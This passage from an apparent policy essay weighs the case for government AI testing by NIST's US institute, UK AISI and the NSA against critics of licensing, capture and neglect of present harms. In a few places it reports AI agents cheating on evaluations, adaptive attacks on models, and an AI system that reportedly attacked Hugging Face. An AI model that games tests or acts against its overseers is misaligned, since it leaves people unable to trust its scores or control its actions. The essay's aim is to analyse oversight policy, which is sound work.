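Sunak also said in the same speech that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, an examiner has to know the right answers, and many of these are state secrets. A company's researchers might be unable to tell a workable design from a plausible mistake, and they normally have no lawful access to the documents they would need to check.

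Cyber operations are a partial parallel. Companies can build practice networks and watch a model attack them, but intelligence agencies know more about which methods foreign hackers use and what those hackers can already do without AI. That knowledge gives a more realistic baseline for measuring uplift. Even Ball, who prefers private auditors to government examiners for checking AI companies, would have national-security agencies work on the threats that the government understands best, such as foreign attempts to hack the companies.

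The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because developers and academic researchers presumably know more than any spy agency about why a model deceives its users. Where the argument holds, it favours testing by the agencies with the secrets rather than by NIST. Trump moved in this direction on 2 June 2026 when he signed Executive Order 14409, which required a small group of agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in a central role. A model that crosses a secret threshold is a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

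This much secrecy has drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, proposed a compromise, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The US institute would do most of the work because, as a civilian standards body, it is more open. It would put sensitive findings in a confidential annex. The NSA would keep a private set of questions and run them on any model submitted to it. Hammond noted that companies already publish uplift results without revealing the questions, so the questions can stay secret without making the whole programme secret.

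### Knowing before the emergency

The UK Government's founding document for UK AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A government that starts studying a technology during a crisis has to guess what the technology can do or take the companies' word for it. It cannot catch up quickly, because it has to hire scarce experts and build computer systems that foreign spies cannot break into.

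Events in June 2026 gave some idea of what such a crisis looks like. According to Ball, the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest frontier model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved for general release, so officials would refuse every request. People who work on AI policy had been saying for three years that the government should learn about the risks early so that it wouldn't overreact when they arrived. Ball evidently thought it had now overreacted. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gave him a personal interest in the matter.

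His account supports the argument for early knowledge, but it also suggests that a testing institute can give a government its own view of a technology only if officials ask for it. The United States already had such an institute, but its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not communicate with other agencies. Senior officials had also fired its new director within days of hiring him.

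### Ball's version and "CAISI+"

Ball is an unusual ally for supporters of government testing. He calls himself a "regulation sceptic", and 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, describes him as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He defended the institute in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025, when the administration's plans to dismiss new employees threatened it.

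He wanted the government to know whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm "in the hands of determined malicious actors", and thought the institute should have more money but no regulatory powers. He blamed the Biden administration for making the subject needlessly divisive by stretching "AI safety" to cover algorithmic bias and misinformation. But he knew of nothing the institute had published that he would call "woke". He hoped it would eventually publish tools for building tests of how well AI does ordinary work, so that a hospital choosing software to update its health records, for example, could check whether it was reliable.

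Ball was impatient with people who call these risks "science fiction". OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. He argued that anyone who dismisses the danger must think the companies are wrong or lying, and should explain why. That is a little easier than he makes it sound, because a company may gain from making its product seem powerful, and its tests may be poor. But if the companies might be wrong about something this serious, that is a good reason for someone else to check. Ball admitted that nobody yet knew how much practical difference such abilities would make, since bioterrorism is surprisingly rare and new technology takes time to spread.

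The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from mid-2025, goes much further and proposes enlarging the institute into a "CAISI+". This body would test for what malicious users could do, and also for "adversarial behavior or goals" in the models themselves, such as deception and power-seeking. A model like that could be dangerous even without a human attacker, because it could work against the people in charge of it.

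CAISI+ would also have a role in national emergencies. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, who could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. It would need a secure computing centre, because some tests require the model's weights and a foreign government might try to steal them. The centre could be small, but it would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one version of its Llama model. It puts the setup cost at $155 million to $275 million and the running cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly seven to fifteen times the institute's $10 million.

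The argument from costs supports both versions equally. If an AI system shuts down a power grid and people die, the harm is the same whether someone directed the system or it acted on its own. Anyone who accepts that argument but wants to test only for malicious use needs a separate reason, such as a belief that models are unlikely to act against their users or that tests for deception don't work well enough. The argument from secret knowledge favours Ball's version, since that knowledge is most useful for assessing threats from weapons and hackers.

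By June 2026, Ball also wanted audits of how companies use their models to build more powerful ones, which could be hard for outsiders to see. But he proposed that government-certified private auditors do this, because they could pay higher salaries and work faster than a federal agency. Other countries might also trust them more.

### Whether testing leads to licensing

Critics on the right often warn of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, describe such a system as one that requires experiments and makes a government licence depend on them. They think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. The critics expect a government that already runs the experiments to add the licence.

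Trump's order of June 2026 is meant to rule this out. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that the administration had briefly considered licensing and decided against it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, acknowledged the fear of mission creep but said that the order forbade licensing and that Trump would not allow it.

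Ball and the LessWrong post argued that the disclaimer would make little difference, because a company may be free to refuse a test but still wants government contracts and the president's goodwill. The post also raised the question of what the next president will do in 2029. When the restrictions on Fable and GPT 5.6 followed within weeks, Ball concluded that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system.

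He seems to be right that companies needed permission, but it is much less clear that testing was the cause. By his own account, the government held the models back without a settled safety standard, and the people at NIST who knew how to test them were reportedly idle for much of that time. A president frightened of a model can try to block it whether or not a testing institute exists, and good test results might give officials grounds to approve it. NIST also has a long record of testing products without licensing them. Since 2017, according to the Brookings commentary, it has ranked facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and nobody needs its approval to sell one. But officials never regarded facial recognition as a national emergency, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

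### Whether a voluntary tester can be independent

Other critics fear the opposite, that a tester relying on voluntary cooperation will be too weak. If a report by the US institute embarrasses a company, the company may submit its next model late or not at all, so the institute's officials have a reason to choose gentle tests or soften their conclusions. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* raises a similar problem with the June 2026 programme, which depends on companies' goodwill, so a developer could rush its model to market.

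People have worried about the industry's influence on the institutes since they were founded. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), one academic wrote that technology executives had conflicts of interest that "run too deep" for them to dominate the discussion, and that Sunak sounded curiously like them. More recently, an Associated Press report that appeared in Spanish as El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* described critics who fear that officials will alter or suppress the US institute's findings in deference to the industry. The institute had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. If findings are suppressed, it may be hard to tell whether the companies or the president's staff wanted that. OpenAI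 had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which could mean that the company wants serious scrutiny or that it doesn't expect the scrutiny to hurt it.

One reply is to use testers whom the companies do not pay. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors for the NSA's programme. These centres' contracts restrict their work for others, so they have no financial stake in the result. This would reduce financial conflicts of interest, but the US institute depends on companies for access to models, and so would a research centre without legal powers.

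A forum post, *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, treats preventing capture as a continuous task. It proposes making audits compulsory only for the companies that spend the most, so that compliance costs do not protect them from smaller rivals. It also proposes comparing each auditor's performance with that of competing auditors and the British and American institutes, so that people would notice if a private auditor regularly missed dangers that UK AISI found. This works only as long as the institutes are not captured too. The Boeing case is a warning, because the regulator that left so much to the manufacturer was a government agency with full legal powers.

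The most direct remedy is a legal right to examine models. This alarms people who worry about licensing, but Congress could grant that right without also granting a right to stop a model's release. The CAISI+ memo asks the White House to study powers of this kind, including the power to demand evidence after an incident. It takes as its example the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel an airline to hand over records after a crash but can't set aviation rules, which are left to another agency.

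## The case for returning NIST to standards and measurement

Kratsios complained about "x-risk evals" in July 2025, less than two months after Lutnick renamed the institute. He said NIST had been "hijacked" and wanted it to publish standards and do measurement science. Industry could then run its own evaluations, with each sector testing AI for the uses that mattered to it.

The word "hijacked" suggests that people with other aims took the agency away from its proper work, and the dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment is the obvious example. But Kratsios also has a view, independent of anyone's motives, about which tests are useful. He explained much of it to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026, in testimony printed in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026).

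### Why Kratsios wants standards rather than tests of frontier models

Kratsios told the subcommittee that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He expects most businesses to use smaller models fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from a particular line of work. The large frontier models never had access to that data.

A bank that fine-tunes a model to check loan applications would learn very little from a government test of a frontier model about how often its own version misreads a payslip. The bank has to test that version itself, preferably by a method that its customers and regulators accept. Kratsios said the greatest work NIST could do was to create the science of measuring such models, so that companies in finance, health or agriculture would have a framework for evaluating the models they use.

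Publishing measurement methods scales better than testing individual models. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), but it could never test every fine-tuned model in the country. A published method costs NIST about the same whether ten companies use it or ten thousand.

He prefers to regulate by sector for similar reasons. He wants the FDA to keep regulating medical diagnostics that use AI, and the aviation regulator to keep regulating drones. He called the European Union's AI Act a mistake because it tries to cover every use with one set of rules.

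This is a good argument about ordinary reliability. A bank loses money when its software misreads payslips, so it has a reason to check for errors. It has no such reason to check whether the model could help a stranger make a nerve agent, because the harm would fall on other people. It also employs nobody who could run the test, and no other sector is responsible for running it. Kratsios is probably right that most AI use will involve smaller, specialised models, but the worst harm may come from a single very capable model, and the case for catastrophic-risk evaluations rests on that possibility.

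George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. He replied that the government should fund researchers who work on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" nobody had demonstrated could do more harm than good. That is an argument against regulation, and NIST doesn't regulate. It is also hard to see how anyone would demonstrate such a harm before it happened without running tests.

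His claim that industry can do its own evaluations holds only if the standards already exist. In September 2026, six large AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that these evaluators had no uniform rules, faced possible conflicts of interest, and had much less power than the companies they assessed. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If she is right, NIST should do more measurement science, as Kratsios wants. But companies can't yet rely on the results of that work, and somebody has to test the models they release in the meantime.

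Kratsios knows this industry well. He was a managing director at Scale AI between his two periods in government (Hendrix 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). Scale now builds tests with the US institute.

### McBride's argument about neutrality

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised a different concern in August 2024, while Biden was still president. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024), he argued that NIST owes its success to keeping politics away from science. He warned that if NIST had to evaluate particular AI systems, people would have "clear incentives" to try to influence the outcome. Interest groups would lobby for results that suit them, and NIST would lose its standing as an objective scientific body at home and abroad.

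The argument has some force. Companies adopt NIST's voluntary standards largely because they believe its work is competent and fair. If NIST tests two companies' models and finds one far more useful to a bioterrorist, the company that did badly has a strong incentive to say the test was biased. It may also become less willing to help NIST write unrelated standards, such as one on protecting AI systems from hackers.

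McBride thought that the "initial cracks" had already appeared. He cited the reported threats to resign over Christiano and the linguist Emily Bender's remark that Biden's order had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". He acknowledged that the reports of resignation threats relied on anonymous sources. Bender's remark shows that a critic disliked NIST's agenda, but not that any company had decided to ignore its standards.

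McBride still thought that NIST was probably a good home for the institute, and he listed evaluations among the agency's past achievements. His objection to politicised testing applies to any administration. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the government study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $5 million for the institute to publish evaluations of frontier models and promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Officials would have to decide what American values are before they could test for them, whereas a chemistry question usually has a right answer. By McBride's reasoning, testing for American values threatens NIST's neutrality at least as much as testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

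People who say testing has distorted NIST could mean that it took money and staff from standards work, changed the agency's guidance, or made people trust the agency less. Each is a factual claim that can be checked separately.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.) The table compares this with NIST's whole budget, taken from the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

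| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | $10 million | $10 million | $27 million |
| NIST as a whole | $1,156.9 million | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million |
| Institute's share | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The 2026 total is a little misleading because it includes $663.2 million for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. Without them, the institute's share was about 0.8%. NIST's laboratories, which do most of its measurement science, received $843.9 million that year (NIST, 2026). If Congress had closed the institute and given its money to the laboratories, their budget would have grown by about 1.2%.

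A critic could fairly answer that the comparison should be with NIST's work on AI rather than with all its work. The agency's AI programme received $56 million in fiscal 2026, and the institute's $10 million was roughly 18% of that. That share is large enough to matter, but it leaves more than four-fifths for other AI work, and Congress might not have given NIST the $10 million for standards instead.

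Budgets don't show whether the institute drew staff away from standards work. Few people are good at measuring AI systems, and Kratsios himself has said that the government struggles to recruit them because companies pay more. Someone who joined the institute might otherwise have worked on standards elsewhere in NIST, or might never have joined the government. The two kinds of work did at least have separate managers. Slides that NIST (2026) showed its outside advisory committee in March 2026 list the institute and the Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's work on AI standards, as separate programmes.

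The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut $325 million from NIST, enough to fund the institute for 32 years. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said this would eliminate 500 laboratory jobs. Congress did not go along with the cut, and Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) described the compromise bill that would reject it. But NIST had already lost many people. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told Kratsios that the agency had fired over 400 employees. Kratsios said that he wasn't familiar with those firings, and that leaders should "right size" agencies to fit their objectives.

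The Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's budget by 54%, though one-off projects again exaggerate the change. Without them, the cut is $330 million, or about 28%, and more than half of that comes from ending a programme that advises small manufacturers. The request would also raise the budget of NIST's AI institute to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI staff, while cutting quantum science by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. Nobody has shown that the science cuts would fund the AI increase. But if testing is crowding out measurement science at NIST, this request is the clearest example so far.

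### What NIST has published on AI

The table lists NIST's main AI guidance and tools from before and after the renaming in June 2025. The 2024 entries come from NIST's account of its work under Biden's order, and most of the later ones come from the March 2026 slides.

| Date | Guidance or tool | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | Managing the risks of AI in general |
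| May 2024 | ARIA | Evaluating the good and bad effects of deploying an AI system |
| July 2024 | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (draft) | Limiting the harmful use of powerful models |
| July 2024 | Dioptra | Free software that measures how attacks degrade an AI system |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity controls for AI (draft outline) | Protecting AI systems from attack |
| By March 2026 | AI 800-2 (draft) | Running automated tests that are valid and repeatable |
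| By March 2026 | AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations |
| By March 2026 | AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment |
| By March 2026 | "Zero drafts" (outlines) | Testing AI systems; documenting models and datasets |
| By May 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Making AI agents secure and able to work together |
| August 2026 | AI 200-2 (draft) | Helping organisations design their own evaluations |

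A zero draft is a rough text that NIST writes as a starting point for private standards bodies. The agent initiative concerns systems that carry out tasks for a user. NIST received about 400 replies when it asked the public how to make such systems secure.

Only the July 2024 misuse draft is mainly about catastrophic risks. The Risk Management Framework predates the institute, while ARIA and Dioptra deal with broader or more ordinary problems. So there is little evidence that testers steered NIST's guidance towards existential risk. The instruction to write about biological weapons and cyberattacks came from Biden's order rather than from people running tests, though a critic may still object to it.

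The later entries are close to what Kratsios asked for. The August draft, for example, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of a one-size-fits-all evaluation (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The slides list three of the others, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, as the institute's own guidelines. The people accused of neglecting standards were writing guidance on measurement while they continued to test models. NIST might have published more without the testing, and some of these documents may have been under way before June 2025, so the list can't prove that testing didn't slow the work on standards. Still, the list makes it hard to argue that an agency has to choose between testing and standards.

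Elected officials have changed NIST's guidance more directly. The Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the Risk Management Framework, and in March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work. Kratsios defended the instruction at the January hearing, saying that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" NIST's efforts and that he hoped to depoliticise the agency as much as possible. People who think the Biden administration politicised the framework will see this as a correction. But some users of AI systems want to manage the risk of misinformation, and NIST would be dropping the topic because the White House told it to. The charge of politics would be much weaker if NIST's scientists had concluded on their own that the topic did not belong in the framework.

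### Whether companies trust NIST less

The best evidence of lost trust would come from the companies and standards bodies that use NIST's work. A survey repeated every few years could show whether they considered that work less impartial after testing began. Neither McBride nor Kratsios cites such a survey or names a company that stopped using a NIST standard because of the institute.

Some indirect evidence points the other way. More than 290 organisations belong to NIST's AI consortium, and over 1,700 people registered for its online session on AI standards in March 2026. This shows that people still consider the agency worth dealing with, but not that they trust it, since a company that distrusts NIST may take part to keep an eye on it.

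In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group of House members wrote that NIST had been "a trusted and impartial leader" in standards for over a century. They were asking for more money for the agency, so praise was to be expected. ASME, an engineering society that publishes its own standards, reported in *House Science Committee Explores AI Action Plan* that members at the January hearing had stressed NIST's importance to American leadership in the field. Both sources mainly show how members of Congress view NIST.

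Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois and a physicist, told the hearing that the European Union was about to give its citizens a digital identity based on standards NIST had developed under President Obama. Those standards are older than NIST's AI institute, so their adoption isn't evidence of what companies think of NIST's guidance on AI. Still, if the testing programme had badly damaged NIST's reputation, one might expect Europeans to hesitate over its other standards too.

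McBride could reply that trust takes years to build and that its loss might not show until a test hurts an important company. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument a prediction. The institute's agreements with companies let it share results confidentially. This makes a public quarrel less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests were fair.

### Why measurement standards need testing

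The main reply to Kratsios is that NIST cannot write good standards for measuring AI unless it measures AI, repeatedly and on real systems.

Some standards need little testing. Foster told the hearing that companies had at least six competing standards for how AI agents communicate with one another. As with the shape of an electrical plug, the hard part is getting everyone to agree, and NIST can help by bringing the companies together. Kratsios said his team had recently been discussing the subject.

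A measurement standard can be wrong even if everybody agrees on it. According to Szakal's *NIST Strategy Overview* (2026), NIST sells over 1,100 reference materials and offers nearly 600 calibration services. A reference material is a sample whose properties NIST has measured so carefully that other laboratories can check their instruments against it. Laboratories can rely on the certificate that comes with it only because NIST measured the sample and knows how large the measurement errors are. Similarly, NIST can't tell companies how much a model's score varies from one run to the next unless somebody has run the test many times.

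NIST has worked like this with software for decades. In 1992 it began the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation for people who build search systems. Every team receives the same documents and the same queries. Each team's system returns a list of the documents that it rates as relevant, and the evaluators then want to know two things:

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

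recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents that exist

If a system returns 50 documents, of which 30 are relevant, its precision is 60%. If the collection contains 120 relevant documents, its recall is only 25%. Nobody can read a million documents to count the relevant ones, so NIST pooled the top results from all the teams and had people judge those. A document that one system misses will often turn up in another's list, so the pool gives a workable estimate of the total. Researchers learned how far to trust this method by using it year after year and checking how much the results changed when they left a team out of the pool.

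NIST's testing of face recognition is a closer parallel to the dispute over AI models, because NIST tests commercial products and publishes the results. A program that compares two photographs can match different people or fail to match photographs of the same person. Developers can nearly always reduce one error by accepting more of the other. To compare products, NIST therefore has to fix the rate of one error, such as one false match per million comparisons, and measure the rate of the other. It runs the software on photographs that developers have not seen.

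This programme is also a problem for McBride's argument. Vendors have money at stake in the rankings, so they have the clear incentives he describes. In 2019 NIST even took on a politically sensitive question, reporting that many programs produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Vendors still continued to submit their software. Evidently an industry won't abandon NIST just because it judges particular products, at least when everyone faces the same test and can see how it works.

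A newer case began in July 2026, under the Trump administration, when NIST launched an evaluation platform called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE. NIST's web page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, calls it the latest in a portfolio of evaluations. NIST's road map (2026) says that the agency should "serve as a neutral 3rd party", the role McBride feared testing would destroy. Under AITE, an organisation with specialised data gives NIST a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on this private data and publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty.

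The platform started with three tasks and results from one model. The tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. This is the kind of sector-by-sector evaluation Kratsios favours, except that a government agency runs the tests.

The institute has learned similar lessons from its testing. Its researchers found that AI agents sometimes cheat on standardised evaluations to get a higher score. They also found that security benchmarks often make models look harder to attack than they are, because a real attacker changes tactics after a failure. To measure this, they built a system that keeps adapting its attacks and used it to compare American and Chinese models. A standard written without such experience might have had companies use tests that give false reassurance.

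The chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the institute is another example. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it and expected them to refuse more often when they rated a question as risky and of little benefit. FedScoop reported that the models did not. Anyone writing a standard on safeguards would want to know that a model can recognise a dangerous question and still answer it.

These precedents have limits. In face recognition, NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, and in text retrieval people can read a document and judge whether it is relevant. Nobody can check a prediction about a biological attack this way, so evaluators rely on proxy tasks. The case for testing also doesn't quite justify everything the institute does. NIST needs to test enough models to learn which methods work, but that doesn't require examining every important model just before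 release. Once a method is settled, another agency could do the routine examinations. Kratsios could accept all of this and still want the institute to do fewer examinations.

### How Kratsios's position changed

Kratsios did not oppose all government testing. The Action Plan, which he helped design, directed NIST to build and maintain evaluations related to national security in the same month that he criticised "x-risk evals". The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, noted the plan's heavy emphasis on federal testing and warned that the government's capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the framework for governing it.

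At the January 2026 hearing, Kratsios said the institute should focus on the "legacy work" on standards. He praised the institute warmly enough to sound like a supporter of making it permanent, but IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* noted that he stopped short of endorsing a law to do so. When Subramanyam asked what the government should do about the risks of AI, Kratsios again talked about measurement, saying that NIST and the institute should develop better ways to evaluate models so that people could trust the ones that businesses deploy.

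In January he had thought that people paid too much attention to evaluating frontier models, but six months later he was asking for money to hire people who could evaluate them. On 22 July 2026 he told the full House Science Committee that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop, he said that it needed the money to attract talented people for temporary periods of government service, and he called the testing of models "important work".

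A single answer is limited evidence. Kratsios's written testimony, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), is mostly about research funding and does not mention the institute. He made the remark only after Jay Obernolte asked whether the institute had enough money, and witnesses rarely tell a friendly congressman that an agency needs less. Obernolte, who was sponsoring the bill to write the institute into law, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year.

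The budget request is better evidence of a change. In April, three months before the hearing, the administration asked Congress to raise the institute's funding to $27 million while proposing to cut most of NIST's other programmes. Of the increase, $11 million was for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The administration presumably would not have requested this if it wanted the institute to concentrate on standards.

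Kratsios did not say which risks the extra staff should test for, so his answer is compatible with more work on cyberattacks and chemical weapons and none on loss of control. But the hearing took place the same week OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte called this a "loss of control" and said it underscored the urgency of the institute's mission, although loss of control was not on the list of tasks Lutnick had given the institute.

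## The case for putting present harms first

Kratsios complained that the government paid too much attention to a handful of frontier models. Many academics and civil society groups agree, but for a different reason. AI already harms people through discrimination, fraud, breaches of privacy and ordinary mistakes, and these critics think a public testing body busy preparing for a catastrophe will neglect those harms.

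The simplest argument is that testing for catastrophic risks takes time away from testing for present harms. An institute with $10 million a year cannot test for everything. If its staff spend a month finding out whether a model could help a terrorist, they cannot spend that month finding out whether landlords' software rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income. Discrimination is also easier to demonstrate, because researchers can count the people the software has rejected.

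### Bias in the institute's working groups

In November 2023 NIST held a public workshop to start forming a consortium of outside organisations around the new institute. In its slides, NIST promised to evaluate the risk and impact of AI "on individuals and society". One of the two officials on the title slide was Reva Schwartz, who led the agency's research on bias in AI.

Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, attended the workshop. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Oduro (2025) recalls that NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". She asked NIST to take up civil society's concerns in all the other groups too, because bias and discrimination affect evaluation, red-teaming and AI-generated content. NIST did not do so, and the Society and Technology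 group became the "Safety & Security" group.

This is one participant's account, and Oduro does not say why NIST changed the group. The new name also does not prove that its members stopped discussing bias. But two documents that NIST published in July 2024 are fairly consistent with her account. In its draft guide to the misuse of powerful models, NIST said explicitly that it was not addressing bias and discrimination. Oduro called this a missed opportunity in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (2024), because people can use models to attack minorities and foreign states can use them to inflame social divisions.

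The other document was NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI. It listed "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of twelve risks, but according to Oduro, the final version gave less specific advice than the draft on how to test for discrimination and involve the people affected. She agreed that the draft was too long but objected to shortening this advice.

Oduro objected mainly to treating bias as a separate topic. If a company's red team works only from the misuse guide, it may never check whether the model treats some groups worse than others.

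### Testing a model without its users

Another criticism concerns method, and would apply even if the institutes had unlimited money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), by a British research body that studies data and AI, appeared when UK AISI was six months old. It gave three reasons why testing models alone cannot establish that AI is safe:

- Developers can game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions.
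- A small change to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so testers may examine one version while the public uses another.
- Safety depends on how people use a model and what surrounds it, so it is not a property of the model by itself.

Suppose an employer wants a model to rank job applications. Testers give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and it scores them equally. The employer then tells it to prefer people with unbroken careers, which counts against women who took time off to raise children. Managers interview the top ten without reading the rest. The result is discriminatory, but the testers could not have discovered this by testing the model alone, because the employer's instruction and the managers' habits were part of the cause.

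The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that model tests needed to be combined with tests in particular settings, incident reports and monitoring after release. In the earlier article, the institute wanted UK AISI to develop such tests with the regulators of each sector. It suggested studying AI tools that the British government was trying out, including their effects on the officials who used them.

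Kratsios also favours testing by sector, but he would leave much of it to industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted laws that would let UK AISI and other regulators demand models and training data, and block products that appeared too unsafe. Its example was voice cloning, which criminals were already using for widespread fraud. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

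The institute's two publications are in some tension. In May 2024 it argued that a testing regime is meaningful only if regulators can refuse approval. Two months later it ranked three uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time, and put licensing and compulsory safety testing last, behind exploring risks and investigating particular models. A regulator with the power to block a model would therefore have had to rely on tests the institute did not yet consider good enough for that purpose, though it thought more research could fix many of their faults.

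The criticism is very persuasive about discrimination and everyday errors, but less so about weapons and cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose the setting and need not use the product as intended. If testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network, that matters whatever product the developer later builds on it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether governments should prioritize catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is likely to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. If so, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become "far more important" than the catastrophes AI safety researchers fear.

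They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They do not claim that an AI catastrophe is impossible. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, which better measurements can't resolve.

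Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on the expected cost of extinction. Insurers can estimate the expected cost of car crashes because they have records of millions of them. Nobody has such records for AI takeovers, or a precise model of how one would happen, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. The same policy would look a thousand times more valuable under a guess of 10% than under a guess of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom on such a weak basis.

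Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They illustrate it with phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Filters on incoming mail, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. For similar reasons, they would stop bioterrorists mainly by screening orders for dangerous materials.

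"AI as Normal Technology" proposes some measures that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. It also proposes "cautiously" adding others, including openly released models, that might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Much of this is an argument against restricting AI rather than against testing it. If research can show whether a speculative risk is real, it makes sense to test whether models deceive their overseers. The authors themselves describe deception as an engineering problem and note that developers already test for it. In May 2026, they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that voluntary tests before release were a relatively mild intervention and, "done well", could give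 defenders time to prepare.

Their case for present harms also differs from Oduro's. They warn that labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk" may be a mistake, because the tasks within it range from deciding someone's claim to reading a scanned form. But they do not oppose regulation, and a legal scholar's review in Jotwell observed that their argument does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

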